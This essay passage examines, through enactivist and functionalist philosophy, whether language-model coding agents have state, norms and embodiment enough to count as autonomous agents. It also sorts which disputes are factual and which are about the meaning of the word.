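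The claim that a language model has no internal state is true of the network considered by itself. With its weights fixed, the network is a function from a context to probabilities for the next token, and a function has no state.

The claim is false for the agent, because its state in Beer's sense includes the text in its context. Suppose two copies of the same agent both read "1 passed, 1 failed", but only one has already opened the test file and seen that the tests expect `None`. That copy will probably edit the function, while the other will probably open the file. Their weights and latest observation are the same, so the difference comes from the earlier text in their contexts.

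Where a coding agent's memory sits has little bearing on whether the agent is merely reactive, though Barandiaran and Almendros would say that the memory in its context is external, like written notes. *Defining Agency* describes a reactive controller as one whose output depends on the input of that instant, through a structure that doesn't change. A coding agent isn't reactive in this sense if its input is only the latest observation. It is reactive if its input is the whole context, but that input includes its own past. *Defining Agency* also points out that even a reactive controller can sometimes use its position in space to do tasks that seem to need memory, so by the paper's own account a lack of internal state shouldn't be decisive.

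Memory files extend the agent's state across sessions. An agent that writes "the full test suite takes an hour, so run only the relevant tests" has changed how it will act next week, which is modulation in the sense of the third equation. Its control over this memory is incomplete because the scaffold may control when to load the file and when to condense a long record.

Long runs also make the prompt a small part of what the model reads. Suppose a user's request takes 200 tokens and the agent then works for 250 steps, each adding 500 tokens. By the end, the request is less than 0.2% of the record, and nearly everything else is the agent's own output or the results of its commands. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that feeding a model's output back into it shifts the asymmetry towards the model, especially inside an agent scaffold, so that the model partly escapes its downhill path by "rewriting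 the landscape". In their abstract, they say that language models fail this condition only partially.

The share of tokens is a poor measure of control, though, because the request still sets the goal, and changing a few words in it could redirect all 250 steps.

The rest of the premise is that the agent doesn't begin anything by itself. That also depends on the scaffold, which could call the model every hour without a user's message. A timer set by engineers would be an outside constraint by Barandiaran and colleagues' criterion. A model that wrote its own routines for what to watch and when to interrupt itself, as Yakushev and colleagues' models did with mixed success, would have a better claim to begin things by itself. But Barandiaran and Almendros would still ask what standard of its own it was following. Their premise about state thus depends on their premise about norms.

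Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes structures that persist if left alone, such as rocks, from structures that last only while matter and energy flow through them, such as tornadoes. A stored context is like a rock, because someone could stop a coding agent in the middle of a task and resume it a year later from the same token. Most organisms would not survive such a pause, although dormant seeds and frozen embryos can. On this account, needing a constant flow isn't sufficient for agency, because a tornado can do nothing to save itself when the weather changes.

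### Whether the medium matters

Functionalists define a mental state by how it relates inputs, other states and outputs. For them, someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast has made an inference, whether the forecast came from a newspaper or an app. A language model can make the same inference. Barandiaran and Almendros, presenting the functionalist case, explain that the model can't carry an umbrella but could tell someone to take one or signal a car to close its windows. On this view, a text agent and a robot can both be agents, though they differ in what they can act on.

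The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". He regards reality as made up of information, and an agent as something that can act on its informational environment with some independence from outside control.

Barandiaran and Almendros think this counts too many systems as agents. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown towards it by the wind is not, and a system's output isn't an action just because the system produced it. Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, but they think language models have the collective intelligence of the people whose writing the models learned from, without agency.

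The bicycle example is an objection to counting every output as an action, but functionalists can also distinguish actions from other outputs. Barandiaran quotes a test from the philosopher Denis Walsh: if a goal-directed system's goal is held fixed while its circumstances vary, the system changes its means to suit them. A coding agent passes this test because, if someone moves a faulty function to another file, it can issue different commands and still fix the function. The wind fails because it has no goal to hold fixed. Barandiaran explains this pattern in living things by their metabolic organization, but the test makes no reference to metabolism. The narrower dispute that remains is whether the goal has to be the agent's own.

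David Chalmers argued in a 2023 lecture that a being with no senses could still think, for example about mathematics. Enactivists can reply that people who imagine such a being draw on their own experience of seeing and touching. The argument also concerns thought rather than agency, since a being that only thought would have no action-perception loop.

Chalmers also holds that a virtual body can support a mind much as a physical one does, because virtual worlds are real in their own way. Some writers sympathetic to enactivism agree with much of this. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2014) accepts that the interface between a machine and its surroundings can be simple once perception and digital action are interwoven inside the machine, but maintains that machines and organisms differ substantially.

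*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) accepts that even ordinary simulated agents are embodied in a formal sense. But it argues that they lack exposure, because nothing in the simulated world can affect their senses, the actions available to them or how they choose. It suggests intermediate cases, such as a simulated agent that has to gather a resource to keep its vision sharp, or one that can lose a limb.

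A developer could build something similar for a computer-use agent by lowering the resolution of its screenshots whenever it ran low on some budget. A coding agent is already slightly vulnerable if its scaffold and memory files are on the machine it works on, since one careless command could end the run or erase its notes. For a functionalist, such vulnerability makes the environment more dangerous but doesn't change what kind of thing the agent is. An enactivist would see it as a step towards agency, although the norms would still come from outside the agent, from the developer who designed the danger.

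Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that models that can process images still lack a loop in which actions produce new sensations that shape the next action. They had in mind a model that analyses a still picture. A computer-use agent does have such a loop, because it clicks, sees the changed screen and uses what it sees to choose its next click.

Enactivists reply that a thermostat also has such a loop. Seeming to have intentions doesn't make a system an agent either. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) use the title word for people's tendency to attribute minds and intentions to AI systems that use language well and whose workings they can't follow. They state that this is something users do, not evidence that the system has intentions.

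### A person and a model together

A third possibility is that the relevant system is the person and the model together. Barandiaran and Almendros call the result midtended agency, because the intention takes shape somewhere between the person's head and the passive tools, such as notebooks, in the usual examples of extended minds.

Barandiaran and Almendros use writing as their example. Ordinary writing involves a fast loop of hands, screen and eyes, in which one sentence leads to the next, and a slower loop in which the writer rereads and decides that a passage isn't quite what they meant. Autocomplete enters the fast loop. It predicts the next words from the current text and perhaps from the writer's earlier documents, the writer accepts or changes them, and the result shapes the next prediction. Writers may then regard a sentence as their own without having written it. Barandiaran and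 Almendros compare autocomplete to feeding predicted motor commands into a moving body, because the environment supplies the kind of prediction that the brain normally makes about its own activity.

Writer and software are coupled in the stepwise sense, since each keystroke can alter the suggestions and each suggestion can alter the next keystroke. The exchange is also quick, and the pair has norms because the writer cares how the text turns out. But as with Froese and colleagues' simulated pair, doing something together that neither could do alone doesn't make two things one agent. It seems simpler to say that the writer is the only agent and the software is an unusually active tool. Barandiaran and Almendros don't really disagree, because in their account the autonomous agent is the person who takes the result as their own.

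Their idea fits autocomplete better than delegated work. A person in a conversation can discard wrong answers as they come, whereas an agent working alone may base later steps on its earlier mistakes. They give the example of a recipe carried out with 98% accuracy that still leaves eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If an agent completed each of 250 steps with 98% reliability and could never recover from an error, it would succeed in fewer than one run in a hundred.

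Barandiaran and Almendros also report the enactivist view that dealing with other people is more like dancing than playing chess by post. A user who sets a coding agent to work and reviews the result an hour later is much closer to the chess player. The user and agent are coupled through requests and reviews, but not during the agent's steps in between.

### Which disagreements are about the word

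Some of these disputes are about facts that an experiment could settle, at least for a given agent, while others are about what the word "agent" should mean.

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's past change how it responds? | Fact | Give copies with different records the same observation |
| Can it change the terms of its exchange with the environment? | Fact | Check whether its scripts and notes alter its later input |
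| Does failure affect its ability to continue? | Fact | Compare its resources and abilities after success and after failure |
| Does it keep to standards that nobody gave it? | Fact | Run it without a task, then disrupt whatever it settles on |
| Must an agent's norms come from its own organization? | Meaning | No experiment |
| Can an agent owe its boundary to an observer? | Meaning | No experiment |

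For current coding agents, the answers to the first two questions are yes, within the limits of the scaffold. The answer to the third is mostly no, though developers could change that. As for the fourth, a model without a task would have to write about something, so picking a project would prove little. Stronger evidence would be the agent returning to the project after an interruption and protecting it from interference, consistently across different prompts. Even then, a sceptic could say that the model was following patterns from its training data, as it does in everything else.

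The question of what counts as agency isn't arbitrary. Barandiaran and colleagues derived their conditions from ordinary uses of words like "action" and presented the definition as a proposal that later results might change. They report that they can hardly imagine a system that meets all three conditions without being an agent, which supports the claim that the conditions are sufficient. Whether all three are necessary depends on examples such as tremors and kittens, which were chosen long before programs could fix software on request.

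Ordinary usage has since moved towards the engineers' sense. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute some of the shift to marketing and want to resist it, because they think calling these systems agents obscures human responsibility for what the systems do. Rafiee and Sutton are also interested in where a system's standards come from, but they are more willing to ask which enactive ideas engineers could build into their systems.

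Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models with the right extensions may already deserve the name "autonomous agent" if it means an automatic system that can carry out a series of tasks efficiently. They object to the name only if it means a system that defines and governs itself. They can accept the first definition, which engineers use, and still hold that nothing in a current language-model agent depends on what it does in the way that a bacterium's survival depends on finding sugar, because that definition doesn't address the question.
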